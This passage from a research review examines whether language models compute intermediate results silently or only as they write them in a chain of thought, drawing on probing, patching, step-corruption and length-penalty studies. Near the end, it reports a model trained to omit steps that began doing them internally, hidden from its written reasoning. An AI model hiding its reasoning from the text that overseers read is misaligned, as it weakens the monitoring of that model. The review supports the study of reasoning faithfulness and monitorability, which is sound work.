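| Problem | Correct answer | Stringing the numbers together |
|---|---|---|
| m = 16 − 5, z = m − 11, b = z + 22 | 22 | 16 − 5 − 11 + 22 = 22 |
| m = 16 − 5, z = 11 − m, b = z + 22 | 22 | 16 − 5 + 11 + 22 = 44 |

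The method is a valid parallel shortcut in the first problem, because numbers can be added in any order, but it fails in the second, where the variable is subtracted and its signs need to be reversed. A model that applies the same method to both is following a heuristic. Lin and colleagues found that leading language models of the time also had trouble when a variable was subtracted, and concluded that these models relied on shortcuts too. The fixed order may be the better comparison for a sub-step in a chain of thought, since a chain usually gives results in the order it uses them.

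A model may not do even a single addition by the method taught at school. According to a blog review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds using learned heuristics and features that work like entries in a lookup table. One such feature responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and favours answers ending in 5. For 26 + 49, this gives the last digit of 75, and another part of the model has to supply the 7. As with the guess at 3 × 14 − 5, any error would come from estimating the other digits, not from the last digit.

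How many steps a model can track silently may also depend on how much it has to remember. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) studied a three-layer model trained to replace its written chain with six hidden steps. At each step of a problem, the model had to multiply the last result by a new number, add 1 and keep the remainder after dividing by 50. Liang and Pan could read every intermediate result from the activations when a problem had two or three steps, but usually only the last one or two results when it had four or more.

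The model can answer correctly without keeping track of every earlier result, so missing values don't necessarily mean that it guessed. For example, multiplying by 10 and taking the remainder after dividing by 50 gives only five possible results, so most of the information about the previous result no longer matters. When Liang and Pan replaced 50 with a prime number, multiplication no longer discarded this information. Accuracy fell, and the intermediate results became hard or impossible to read.

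### Whether sub-results exist before the chain states them

A model with a chain of thought can compute a result early and write it down later. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Three worked examples showed the models how to set out the chain. For this problem, a model copied both equations, wrote B = 5, substituted this into the first equation and wrote A = 6. The models got nearly all of these problems right.

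Kudo and colleagues trained a separate probe for every variable, layer and position in the text, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. No sum appeared in both sets, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising sums. They counted a value as available once a probe could read it with more than 90% accuracy. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best accuracies for variables needed for the answer were:

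| Operations needed to get the value | Before the chain | During the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 36–51% | 100% |
| 2 | 17–23% | 95–100% |
| 3 | 18% | 100% |

No value that required a calculation reached 90% probe accuracy before the chain began. This was also true of the other eight models that Kudo and colleagues tested on two-operation problems. During the chain, each value became readable only a few tokens before the model wrote it. The patching results were consistent with this, since replacing activations from the chain could change the final answer but replacing those from the question could not. Kudo and colleagues conclude that models compute sub-answers as they write them and that the chain faithfully describes the computation.

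However, the probes read values one operation away far more often than values two operations away, perhaps because the model had begun to compute the easier values early. Merin repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and got higher accuracies. Before the chain, the probe read the sub-answer (B in the example) with 64% accuracy and the final answer with 32%, compared with 50.5% and 17.9% in the original study. He then examined what the probe was reading.

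A genuine sub-answer should depend on the operation, so the activations should encode 5 for "3 + 2" and 1 for "3 − 2". Merin found that the activations mixed the two numbers, but he couldn't show that the mixture depended on the operation. This doesn't rule out an early sub-answer, because in another experiment the test was equally inconclusive three tokens before the model wrote the sub-answer.

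In 40 pairs of problems, he also replaced all the activations from layer 12 upwards at the end of the sub-answer's equation with those from the other problem in the pair. He did the same at the last token of the prompt. Neither replacement ever changed the sub-answer the model wrote.

This check supports Kudo and colleagues, but it's small and wasn't part of Merin's preregistered plan. The chain also copies the equation before solving it, so even if the model had already computed 5, it could recompute it from the copied "2 + 3".

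Merin therefore tried a shorter chain that goes straight to "B = 5, A = 6". This time, replacing the activations at the end of the equation changed the written sub-answer in 96% of pairs. But replacing only the part that encoded the equation's last digit had the same effect. When he left that part alone and replaced the part associated with the sub-answer, the written value changed in 2% of pairs. The model was mostly using that position to get the number it needed for the sum, rather than the sum itself.

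### The same problem without a chain

Merin also made Qwen2.5-7B answer these two-operation problems immediately, and it got 69% of them right. If the model computed B when it read "B = 2 + 3" and carried the 5 forward, the 5 should be somewhere in the activations between that equation and the answer. To test this, he used pairs of problems with the same answer but different sub-answers. For example, one might reduce to 1 + 5 and the other to 2 + 4, where the sub-answers are 5 and 4. If the model was carrying the sub-answer, moving the 4 into the first problem should produce 1 + 4 = 5, which is not the answer to either problem.

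He replaced everything at all five positions between the equation and the place where the answer begins, at every layer. The predicted answer appeared in only 0.2–0.3% of pairs, so the model did not carry the sub-answer forward on its own. The method could detect a value that the model used, because replacing one of the original numbers at its own position produced the predicted answer in 88–90% of pairs.

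When Merin used problems with different answers, replacing the same five positions produced the other problem's answer in about 8% of pairs, mostly because of the equals sign just before the answer. These positions may have carried something else, possibly a partly computed final answer or copies of the inputs held together.

The model kept drawing on the original numbers through layer 23 of 28. Merin can't tell whether it does both operations late and close together or looks up the answer for the whole combination of three digits. His results cover only one of the nine models and one type of single-digit problem, and he says the method can't show whether a sub-answer exists early when the model does write a chain.

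### Answers that are readable before any reasoning

On other tasks, the final answer does seem to be present before the chain begins. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, asked five small models questions with two possible answers. They trained probes on the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", just before the models began to write. A probe's score is 1 if it perfectly separates the cases where the model goes on to answer yes from those where it answers no, and 0.5 if it does no better than chance. Averaged over the five models, the results are:

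| Task | Gain in accuracy from a chain | Probe score before the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Is a social interaction acceptable? | −0.2 points | 0.996 |
| Does a statement contain an anachronism? | 1.2 points | 0.996 |
| Is a statement about sports plausible? | 9.4 points | 0.910 |
| Does a conclusion follow from its premises? | 9.7 points | 0.748 |

The probes were least accurate on logical deduction, where writing a chain of thought helped most. Cox and colleagues take this to mean that models work out those answers while writing. But the chain helped almost as much on the sports questions, where the probes still did well. Within logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from a chain, 24 points, and also had the highest probe score, 0.878.

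Pushing the activations towards the opposite answer often changed the model's answer, and did so more often than equally strong pushes in unrelated directions. When the answer changed, the models sometimes invented facts to match, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. Cox and colleagues applied the push at every token while the model was writing, so the result shows that the direction found by the probe can influence an answer, but not that the model had settled on its answer beforehand and kept to it. The effect was also much weaker in a model trained to reason in writing.

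In *MicroLens*, Zahedi and colleagues used lenses to look for the final answer among all the activations for the question. They asked Gemma-3-4B-it 100 questions of each of four types and kept the ones it got right. For comparison, they also looked for a plausible wrong answer. The ranges cover the two lenses:

| Type of question | Correct out of 100 | Right answer readable before the chain | Wrong answer readable |
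|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve one fact | 80 | 89–92% | at most 5% |
| Combine two facts | 44 | 39–43% | at most 5% |
| Follow several steps (deduction or tracking a situation) | 73 | 53–63% | at most 5% |
| Put objects in order using clues | 61 | 5–7% | 16–20% |

The right answer was often readable in the model's activations before the model wrote anything, except in the ordering puzzles. But Zahedi and colleagues didn't change any activations in this part of the study, so they didn't test whether these answers affected what the model went on to write. The answers may not have affected it, since the study had already found that Texas could be readable at a position where the model wasn't using it.

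Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, followed the answer through the whole chain. They trained probes on 12 tasks with two models: Qwen3-32B, and a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained on these tasks. In one task, the model had to say whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. It went through the list in writing and updated its count as it went. This is how often the probes could read the final answer at the end of the process:

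| Point in the chain | Trained Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Two items left to check | 51% | 52% |
| One item left to check | 51% | 51% |
| All items checked | 97% | 94% |

With one item left, the model had already written its count, and the last item was in the question. It only had to check that item and decide whether the total was odd or even, but the probes did no better than chance. The model seems not to have done this sub-step until that point in the text. This is some of the most direct evidence about a single sub-step in a chain that the model wrote freely. Merin showed that a failed probe is weak evidence, but here the same probe worked almost perfectly one step later.

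On general knowledge questions, by contrast, Xu and colleagues found a signal of the answer in the first few tokens of the chain. The signal was rough, and on almost every task the answers they could read at that point were less accurate than those the model gave when it had to answer immediately. They call this signal a gist of the answer, based on familiar patterns.

The early signal was still useful. When it was strong, the method stopped the chain of thought and made the model answer. Qwen3-32B could skip the chain on 16.2% of common-sense questions and 12.4% of MMLU questions with almost no change in overall accuracy. The method never skipped the chain on the counting task.

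### How far depth explains the difference

Depth explains much of this. Single facts are usually readable before the chain of thought begins, and answers that require combining two facts are readable less often. In Kudo and colleagues' arithmetic problems, probe accuracy before the chain falls by more than half when a problem goes from one operation to two. Answers to ordering puzzles, which require considering several clues together, are among the least readable.

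But there are exceptions. In *MicroLens*, answers that needed several steps were readable more often than those that needed two facts. Many of the multi-step questions had only a few possible answers, such as true, false or unknown, so a rough impression may have been enough to pick the right one. In the counting task, the final answer was unreadable even with only one item left to check, although the model could in principle do the whole count in a single pass.

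A model's ability to answer without a chain doesn't fully explain the difference either. Qwen2.5-7B solves most of the two-operation arithmetic problems when it must answer immediately, scoring 69% in Merin's test and 77.8% in Kudo and colleagues' test. But when it is allowed to write a chain, probes can read the final answer before the chain starts in only 32% and 17.9% of cases, respectively. The model can calculate the answer without writing out the steps, but it appears not to do so until its output requires the result.

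These comparisons also mix final answers with sub-answers. Cox, Zahedi and Xu, with their colleagues, looked for the final answers to whole questions. Kudo and colleagues and Merin also looked for sub-answers, but in chains where the model went on to write them. In the running example, this would mean looking for the 42 inside the model when the chain includes it. None of these studies looked for the 42 inside the model when the chain left it out, or changed it there to see whether the 37 changed too.

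The kind of operation may matter as much as the number of operations. In Merin's two experiments, both on Qwen2.5-7B, the model read a city's name and found the country by layer 4, well before it needed that fact. With arithmetic, it was still using the original numbers at layer 22, and there was no sign that it carried a separate sub-answer forward. If this holds for other models and inside long chains, a model may often recall a fact that follows from a name without writing it out, because reading the name is enough to retrieve it. A sum or a count would be more likely to appear only when the model is about to write it.

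## Experiments that alter, cut or delete the written steps

Researchers can also test what a model relies on by changing its chain of thought and seeing whether the answer changes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues set the pattern in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut chains short, inserted mistakes or reworded them, and then had the model answer from the altered text. If the answer changes, the model relied on the altered part; if it doesn't, the model may have reached the answer without that part.

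To test whether a model can do a step silently by deleting it from the written chain, you would remove the 42 from the chain for (((3 × 14 − 5) × 8) − 96) ÷ 4, stop the model from writing it again, and see whether it still gets the next result, 37. Most experiments track only the final answer, and many let the model write the missing result again, so they provide less evidence about single sub-steps than they might seem to.

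### Corrupting one step and letting the model continue

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that a model had solved correctly in at least three written steps, changed one step in each, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. In one example, someone with five apples buys three more, but the altered step has her buying seven, for a total of 12. The model can give the right answer, 8, without mentioning the change (a bypass), point out the mistake and correct it, or carry on with 12.

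The main experiment used Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, and produced 21,238 continuations. On GSM8K, Jia and Mu changed a number or an operation. On MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, they changed the text, for example by confidently asserting a wrong answer or reversing a conclusion.

| Benchmark | Accuracy before any change | Bypass | Self-correction | Wrong answer follows |
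|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The harder a benchmark was for the model, the more often it followed the error.

The last column is the most reliable, because two people who labelled 500 continuations never disagreed about whether the model had followed the error. Another model, Claude Haiku, separated the bypasses from the self-corrections, and the share of recoveries it labelled as bypasses ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four versions of its instructions. The two people labelled most of the supposed self-corrections as bypasses, so the true bypass rates on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard are probably higher than in the table.

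The annotators also found that some of the apparent errors on BIG-Bench Hard were scoring mistakes. In a small random sample, they counted followed errors in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard continuations, 15% of those from MMLU and none from GSM8K. The benchmarks rank in the same order, but the gap between the last two is smaller.

### The same change on an easy task and a hard one

GSM8K was the easiest benchmark and also the only one where Jia and Mu had changed numbers, so the low error rate could have come from either. To separate the two, they made text changes on GSM8K and numerical changes on the multi-step arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard. These are the shares of continuations that followed the error:

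| Type of change | GSM8K | Multi-step arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Text | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Gemma followed numerical errors about 16 times as often on the harder multi-step arithmetic as on GSM8K. The size of the error hardly mattered on the multi-step arithmetic, where adding 1 to a number led to a wrong answer 68.1% of the time and doubling it 66.4%. The low rate on GSM8K is therefore due to the task, not the kind of change.

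On the harder arithmetic, though, the kind of change mattered a lot. But when Jia and Mu fitted a regression to 28,584 continuations, they attributed 98.8% of the variation it explained to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of change. This probably overstates the role of difficulty, because the hardest of their four difficulty levels contained only numerical changes, so some of the effect of changing a number was counted as an effect of difficulty.

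Jia and Mu repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1:

| Benchmark | Llama: accuracy | Llama: wrong answer follows | DeepSeek distillation: accuracy | DeepSeek distillation: wrong answer follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.3% | 12.4% | 38.5% | 5.1% |
| MMLU | 40.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40.1% | 65.5% | 20.2% | 16.8% |

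Llama shows the same pattern as Gemma, with more errors throughout. It followed numerical errors about 78% of the time on multi-step arithmetic and 12% on GSM8K. The pattern is much weaker in the DeepSeek model, which followed fewer errors on MMLU than on GSM8K.

The DeepSeek model works through the problem at length in a separate block of text before it writes up its solution in numbered steps. Jia and Mu altered the write-up, so the model could have copied the right value from its earlier reasoning. This may be a simpler explanation than the one they suggest, which is that training in reasoning gave the model a habit of checking its work.

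### Why a bypass isn't proof of a silent step

The 94.5% bypass rate on GSM8K might suggest that Gemma does most of its arithmetic silently. But the model could keep writing after the altered step, and the original question was still there. Suppose the altered step is 3 × 14 = 43. The model might continue in any of these ways:

- It writes "42 − 5 = 37", which puts the correct product back into the text.
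- It starts again from the question and writes out the whole calculation.
- It writes "this leaves 37", without the 42 appearing anywhere.

All three count as bypasses if the model doesn't comment on the mistake. Only the last could involve a silent step, and even then the model might have recalled or guessed the 37. One of Jia and Mu's examples is of the first kind. The altered step gives "not True" as true, and the model recovers in writing by using the correct value, false, in its next line to evaluate the whole expression.

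Jia and Mu say they measure whether the chain affects the answer, not whether it reflects the model's internal computation. They also trained probes that could often predict from Gemma's activations whether it would follow an error. Shifting the activations along the probes' directions mostly failed to change its behavior, so the probes don't explain how it recovers.

Following an error also does not show that a problem is deep. Within MMLU, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts. Global-facts questions mostly require recalling a single fact, so there is little to compute in sequence, yet their rate is about the same as for college mathematics (52.2%). Both subjects are hard for the model. The global-facts figure rests on only 54 continuations, but it may be high because a model that is unsure of a fact has little basis for rejecting a confident wrong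 statement about it.

Sports questions are another example. Cox and colleagues found that, before the chain begins, probes can usually read a model's answer about whether a sports statement is plausible. Yet in Jia and Mu's experiment, Gemma followed the planted error on such questions 85.1% of the time. Even if some of these are scoring mistakes, later text can evidently still override an answer already present in the activations.

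The effect of an error's position is hard to interpret. Gemma followed 33.5% of errors planted a quarter of the way through the chain and 22.5% of those planted three quarters of the way through. An early error leaves more room to redo the work, which should make recovery easier, but it also leaves more later steps that can build on it. Gemma followed 19.7% of errors when one or two steps were left and 41.0% when nine or more were left. Jia and Mu conclude that the number of remaining steps, the position in the chain and the difficulty of the task all play a part, but they didn't have enough data to fully separate the three.

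### When the model copies the stated answer

A drop in accuracy can also be misleading, because a model may simply copy an answer that appears in the text. Worked solutions in GSM8K usually end with a line that gives the answer. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave such solutions to Qwen2.5-3B with the last third of the steps corrupted, and accuracy fell by 76 percentage points. When Garcia removed the answer line before corrupting the steps in the same way, accuracy fell by only 4 points. Nearly all of the original drop therefore came from corrupting the answer line.

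Garcia also gave models correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer line. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave that wrong answer between 63% and 100% of the time. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, did so 30% of the time, and Qwen2.5-32B about 1%. The problem is serious for small models, which many of these experiments use, but may largely disappear in bigger ones.

On 60 artificial problems whose solutions don't end by restating the answer, corrupting the first third of the chain lowered accuracy the most, by 77 points. Garcia recommends that anyone running a corruption test first check how well the model does from the question alone, note where the answer appears in the chain, and corrupt every part instead of just one.

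This objection applies only partly to Jia and Mu, because they deleted everything after the altered step, including any answer line. But some of their text changes assert a wrong answer, which the model could copy. On MMLU, confidently asserting a wrong answer led to an error 31.0% of the time, compared with 8.5% for contradicting a premise. When Jia and Mu inserted a wrong answer into Llama's GSM8K solutions, Llama treated the assertion as its final answer and wrote nothing more in 97.7% of cases. They left that result out of their main comparisons.

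Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, studied copying in three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Liu took GSM8K problems that each model had solved, altered the model's own chain, and made it give the final answer at once:

| What the model was given | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Correct steps, wrong final number | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
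| Correct steps, cut before the answer first appears | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| Wrong steps, correct final number | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
| The original chain | 100% | 99.6% | 60.4% |

Corrupting every intermediate result made almost no difference as long as the right answer was still there. Changing the final number was disastrous, even with all the earlier steps intact. (Gemma did poorly even with its original chain because the format of the test didn't suit it.)

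Whether the models copied a number at the end depended on how the text presented it. Qwen copied a wrong number 89% of the time when it was presented as the answer, but only 21% of the time when it was presented as a note. Larger models were more selective. Qwen2.5-7B copied a wrong final number less than 10% of the time, although it still relied heavily on the correct answer being in the chain.

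Altering a finished chain mostly tests how the model reads it, so these results don't show that the models ignored their steps while writing them. A model can calculate each result as it writes the chain and then copy the last one into its answer. Liu makes no claim about what happens during writing, and Garcia found that models rarely settled on an answer early in the chain.

### The nearest thing to a test of one sub-step

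The third row of Liu's table reports a test close to the one missing from studies of no-CoT accuracy. A model's own solution is cut off after about 80% of the text, and the model must immediately give a later result. In the five-operation example, this is like showing a model 42, 37, 296 and 200 and asking for the final answer. Qwen got about 40% of these problems right, compared with 11% when given only the question, so it was using the written results.

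However, 74–77% of the answers that the models recovered were only one operation away from the last result in the text. Getting from 200 to 50 takes one division, so there is no intermediate value to work out silently. The other quarter of Qwen's correct answers may have needed two or more operations, but they cover about 10% of the problems, which is roughly the share Qwen solved with no chain at all. There is therefore little sign that it could skip a result inside a solution. These models are very small, and larger ones might do much better on the same test.

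Liu's test also shows that copying can hide a model's ability to do the last operation itself. Qwen got 7.6% right when the written steps were correct but the final number was wrong, and 39.9% when that number was removed.

### Erasing and shuffling a finished chain

He and colleagues altered the chains of larger reasoning models on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and on AIME. They used three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and Qwen3-32B. Each model wrote its full chain and then had to answer immediately from the altered version.

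Replacing the chain with filler lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 percentage points, though the models still solved 13–33% of the problems. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points on AIME 2024 and 69 points on AIME 2025. The models therefore needed something in their chains, but the experiment doesn't show which steps they needed, since the filler replaced all of them.

Cutting the chain short is more informative. He and colleagues kept the first part of each of Qwen3-32B's chains and checked whether the final answer already appeared in it. On the 2024 AIME, they found:

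| Share of the chain kept | Correct answers | Chains in which the answer already appears |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| 75% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

At every cut, the model got slightly fewer problems right than the number whose answer already appeared in the text before the cut. It seems the model could rarely finish a partial solution without writing out the rest. But the cuts fall at fixed percentages, so many operations may have been left. A model that can't do the last quarter of a competition problem in one pass might still be able to do two operations.

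Shuffling the sentences of the finished chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. The model had already done the reasoning in order, so after the shuffle it only had to find the sentence with the answer. The result therefore doesn't show that the order of the reasoning is unimportant. Shuffling individual tokens lowered accuracy to the level of an empty chain, even though the answer was still intact in 33–45% of the shuffled chains.

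Liu's smaller models were more sensitive to the order of their steps, mainly because shuffling moved the answer away from the end. When Liu kept the answer step at the end and shuffled the rest, Qwen recovered 99% of the accuracy it had lost and Llama recovered 93%. Shuffling reduced accuracy much more on logic problems with letters as answers, where the models had no final number to copy.

### Steps after the answer has settled

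Reasoning models often continue after they have found an answer, by checking it or trying another method. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which the answer settles. They cut each chain after every sentence, made the model answer, and measured its confidence. They used mathematics problems, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions, and excluded any that the model could answer without a chain.

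Confidence usually rose in one large jump. When gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, worked on MATH-500, the biggest rise from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second biggest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the biggest rise the commitment boundary. It came 13–23% of the way through the chain in Google's Gemma 4 26B and 43–68% of the way through in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the task. After this boundary, the model's answer hardly changed, even when the text contained expressions of doubt.

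They then changed numbers at random in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to the 2025 AIME. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they changed 20% of those after it. Keeping the answer was easier when the later numbers were changed, because the model still had the complete, unaltered first part of the chain. When the earlier numbers were changed, it had only the damaged first part.

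The steps after the boundary are unnecessary for the answer, but not necessarily shallow. If a model has written 50 and then checks that 50 × 4 = 200, deleting the check leaves no gap in the calculation. But if you delete 42 on the way to 37, the model has to compute 42 silently or reach 37 another way. So a model that halved its usual chain by leaving out the checks would not be doing any more work silently than before.

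The boundary would be evidence of silent steps if it came before the answer appeared in the text, because the model would have finished the calculation without writing the rest. Probes can detect some answers before they appear in the chain, but an early answer could also be a guess that later steps happen to confirm. On AIME, results from He and colleagues suggest that models seldom reach the answer much before they write it.

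Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, report a similar point in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They corrupted one step, deleted the rest, and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer weakened. The effect was largest about 70–85% of the way through the chain. They call this point the reasoning horizon and conclude that steps after it contribute little and that developers could cut them.

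This evidence is weaker, partly because the horizon is by definition the step with the largest effect, so every set of chains has one. On logic puzzles with 16 steps, it fell on the last step for two of the three models, so there were no later steps to cut. A weak effect also has two possible explanations, which are very different for a sub-step. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have hardly used the step, or that the earlier steps may already have been enough.

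Gemma-2-9B solved 99% of the logic puzzles, yet corrupting its written steps made it favour the right answer more strongly. In that case, the steps hindered the model, which could reach the answer without them.

### Important steps inside the chain

You can also measure a step's importance without corrupting anything. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, stopped small Qwen3 models after each step and had them finish the solution 50 times. A step counts as consequential if adding it changes the chance of reaching the original answer by more than 10 percentage points. In one solution to a geometry problem, two almost identically worded sentences proposed looking for a mistake. The first didn't change the chance of reaching the original answer, but the second raised it from about 52% to 94% because it led to a sign error.

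Consequential steps were relatively rare. Most solutions to the harder AIME problems had at least one, but fewer solutions to GSM8K and MATH-500 problems did. The other steps may still have been necessary, because the measure only detects points where a solution could have gone another way, and routine arithmetic is rarely one of them. For example, a model stopped just before it writes 3 × 14 = 42 will almost certainly write that step when it continues. Adding the step for it therefore changes almost nothing, even if the rest of the calculation depends on the 42.

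Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, deleted steps from the chains of thought of five reasoning models, using only mathematics problems that a model usually failed without a chain of thought. They first removed sentences that gave away the answer and cut everything after the point where the model could answer. They then deleted further steps one at a time, as long as the model still got the answer right in at least four of five attempts. Their best method left only 18–31% of the steps.

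Deleting steps in random order worked almost as well, leaving 22–33%, which suggests that much of the text was redundant. Reasoning models repeat results, describe plans and try approaches they later abandon. The result therefore does not establish that models can do most of a solution without writing it out, and nobody counted how many operations separated the steps that remained.

Both groups also tested whether a reader could pick out the important steps from the text. Nikankin and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could tell important steps from removable ones at most 60% of the time, while probes on the reasoning model's activations did so at least 80% of the time. The labels came from a method that uses the model's internal signals, which may have given the probes an advantage, although the researchers also checked the probes against other labels. Du and colleagues found that language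 models spotted consequential steps better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of the best possible score. Extra training helped a lot on solutions with wrong answers, but much less on correct solutions.

Deleting steps from a finished chain is also a limited test of whether a model can do those steps silently, because the results it derived from them are still in the text. If a chain works out 3 × 14 = 42 and then 42 − 5 = 37, and you delete the 42 but leave the 37, the model can continue from 37 to the final answer of 50 without the 42. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the model could have got from 3 × 14 − 5 to 37 without writing the product.

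## Which sub-steps models write out and which they leave out

When the output format is not fixed, a model can write out each intermediate result or go straight to a later one. Skipping a result saves tokens, which makes the answer faster and cheaper, but the model then has to get the later result right without the skipped one written down.

### What a skipped step costs

Suppose a model gets each silent step right 94% of the time, and any mistake ruins the answer. If mistakes are independent, meaning that one mistake makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance of getting ten steps right is 0.94 to the power of ten, or 54%. For twenty steps, it is the 29% mentioned earlier. Small differences in reliability matter a great deal:

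| Success rate of each silent step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 73% | 54% | 29% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |

If training rewards only correct answers, a model should learn to write out any step that it gets right more often when it writes the step out. When its success rates with and without writing are nearly equal, the choice hardly affects the reward, and the model may keep doing whatever it did before. Depth matters only because it tends to lower the success rate without writing, so a model might solve three easy sums in a row without writing them out and still write out a single obscure fact.

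The independence assumption can make skipping steps look less reliable than it is. Suppose the 94% is an average over two kinds of problem. On nine problems in ten, the model gets each step right 99% of the time, and on the tenth, which involves an unfamiliar operation, only 49% of the time. It would then get all twenty silent steps right on about 74% of problems, instead of 29% if errors were independent, because most of its mistakes would fall on the unfamiliar problems, which it would almost always fail anyway. A model can also notice an implausible result later and redo the work in writing. If it writes out the steps it finds hard, the ones it skips will be more reliable than average.

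But the assumption can also make skipping look safer than it is. A success rate of 94% might hold only for steps whose inputs are already in the text. If the model skips two steps in a row, the second has to use a value that exists only in the activations. Detkov and colleagues found that large models had this weakness when chaining two recalled facts.

### Rewards for shorter chains

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?* that people skip steps to save time and effort, but language models have no such motive. Developers can create an incentive to skip steps by adding a length penalty to the reward in reinforcement learning. In the usual formula, given in *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), the reward is 1 − γ × (number of tokens) for a correct answer, where γ is a small number, and 0 for a wrong answer.

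Suppose γ = 0.0001 and the chain is 2,000 tokens long, so that a correct answer receives a reward of 0.8. Leaving out a 20-token step raises this to 0.802, which improves the expected reward only if the model keeps at least 99.75% of its previous chance of being right. If the model always gets a step right when it writes it out, but only 94% of the time when it doesn't, leaving the step out would have to save more than about 510 tokens. Under a mild penalty like this one, a model should skip a line of arithmetic only if it almost never gets it wrong without writing it out.

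Repetition and unnecessary checks are much safer to cut, because dropping them rarely changes the answer. Reasoning chains contain plenty of both. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* found that in longer chains, a smaller share of the steps contribute much to solving the problem. It criticises ordinary length penalties for treating all steps as equally valuable, and proposes distributing the penalty according to each step's contribution.

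Length penalties also differ in when they are strongest. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes some that are more lenient on long responses, some that change with the model's accuracy, and some that reward a model for meeting a target length stated in the prompt. The penalty in *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) compares each correct response with the average length of the correct responses to the same question, and is strongest on simple questions. Under this penalty, a model would have more incentive to skip writing out an easy subtraction when it is the whole question than when it is one line of a hard problem. It is not known whether a model that learns to skip it in the first case also skips it in the second.

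*Think Dense, Not Long* reports that simply adding a length penalty to the reward for correct answers often lowers performance. The paper attributes the loss to flaws in how the penalty works, including a mismatch between its strength and the difficulty of the question. Performance would also fall if models skipped writing out steps they can't do reliably without writing them, but the reported loss doesn't have to come from this.

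More direct pressure to skip steps can lower accuracy. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) report that a 3-billion-parameter model trained with a reward that favoured omission began leaving out steps when solving equations and doing them internally, while its accuracy fell from almost 100% to about 60%.

Writing out more steps may also introduce errors. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) sorted a model's answers to each question by length. For a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, accuracy was highest among the shortest answers on MATH and the third-shortest on GSM8K. The paper suggests that small errors compound in longer chains. But *Critical Thinking* (2025), which found a best length for every combination of model and task, suggests that a long chain may also be a sign that the model made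 a mistake and had to backtrack. In that case, shortening the chain wouldn't prevent the mistake.

The best length may also depend on the model. Nadgir and colleagues' theory implies that it shrinks as models become larger and more capable. This fits the reliability calculation, because a model that makes fewer errors in steps it doesn't write out gains less from writing them.

### Teaching small models to stop writing steps

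Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, showed that a model can learn to do without steps it once wrote. They first trained it to write full working, then removed a few tokens at a time from the start of the working and continued training, until only the question and answer remained. Removing tokens faster, or from the end, worked less well. These are the accuracies with full working, after training on answers alone, and after gradual removal:

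| Task | Model | Full working | Answers alone | Gradual removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4-digit multiplication | GPT-2 Small | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 5 × 5-digit | GPT-2 Small | 100% | 1% | 95% |
| 9 × 9-digit | GPT-2 Small | 100% | 0% | 99% |
| GSM8K | GPT-2 Small | 41% | 13% | 30% |
| GSM8K | Phi-3 3.8B | 74% | 28% | 31% |
| GSM8K | Mistral 7B | 68% | 38% | 51% |

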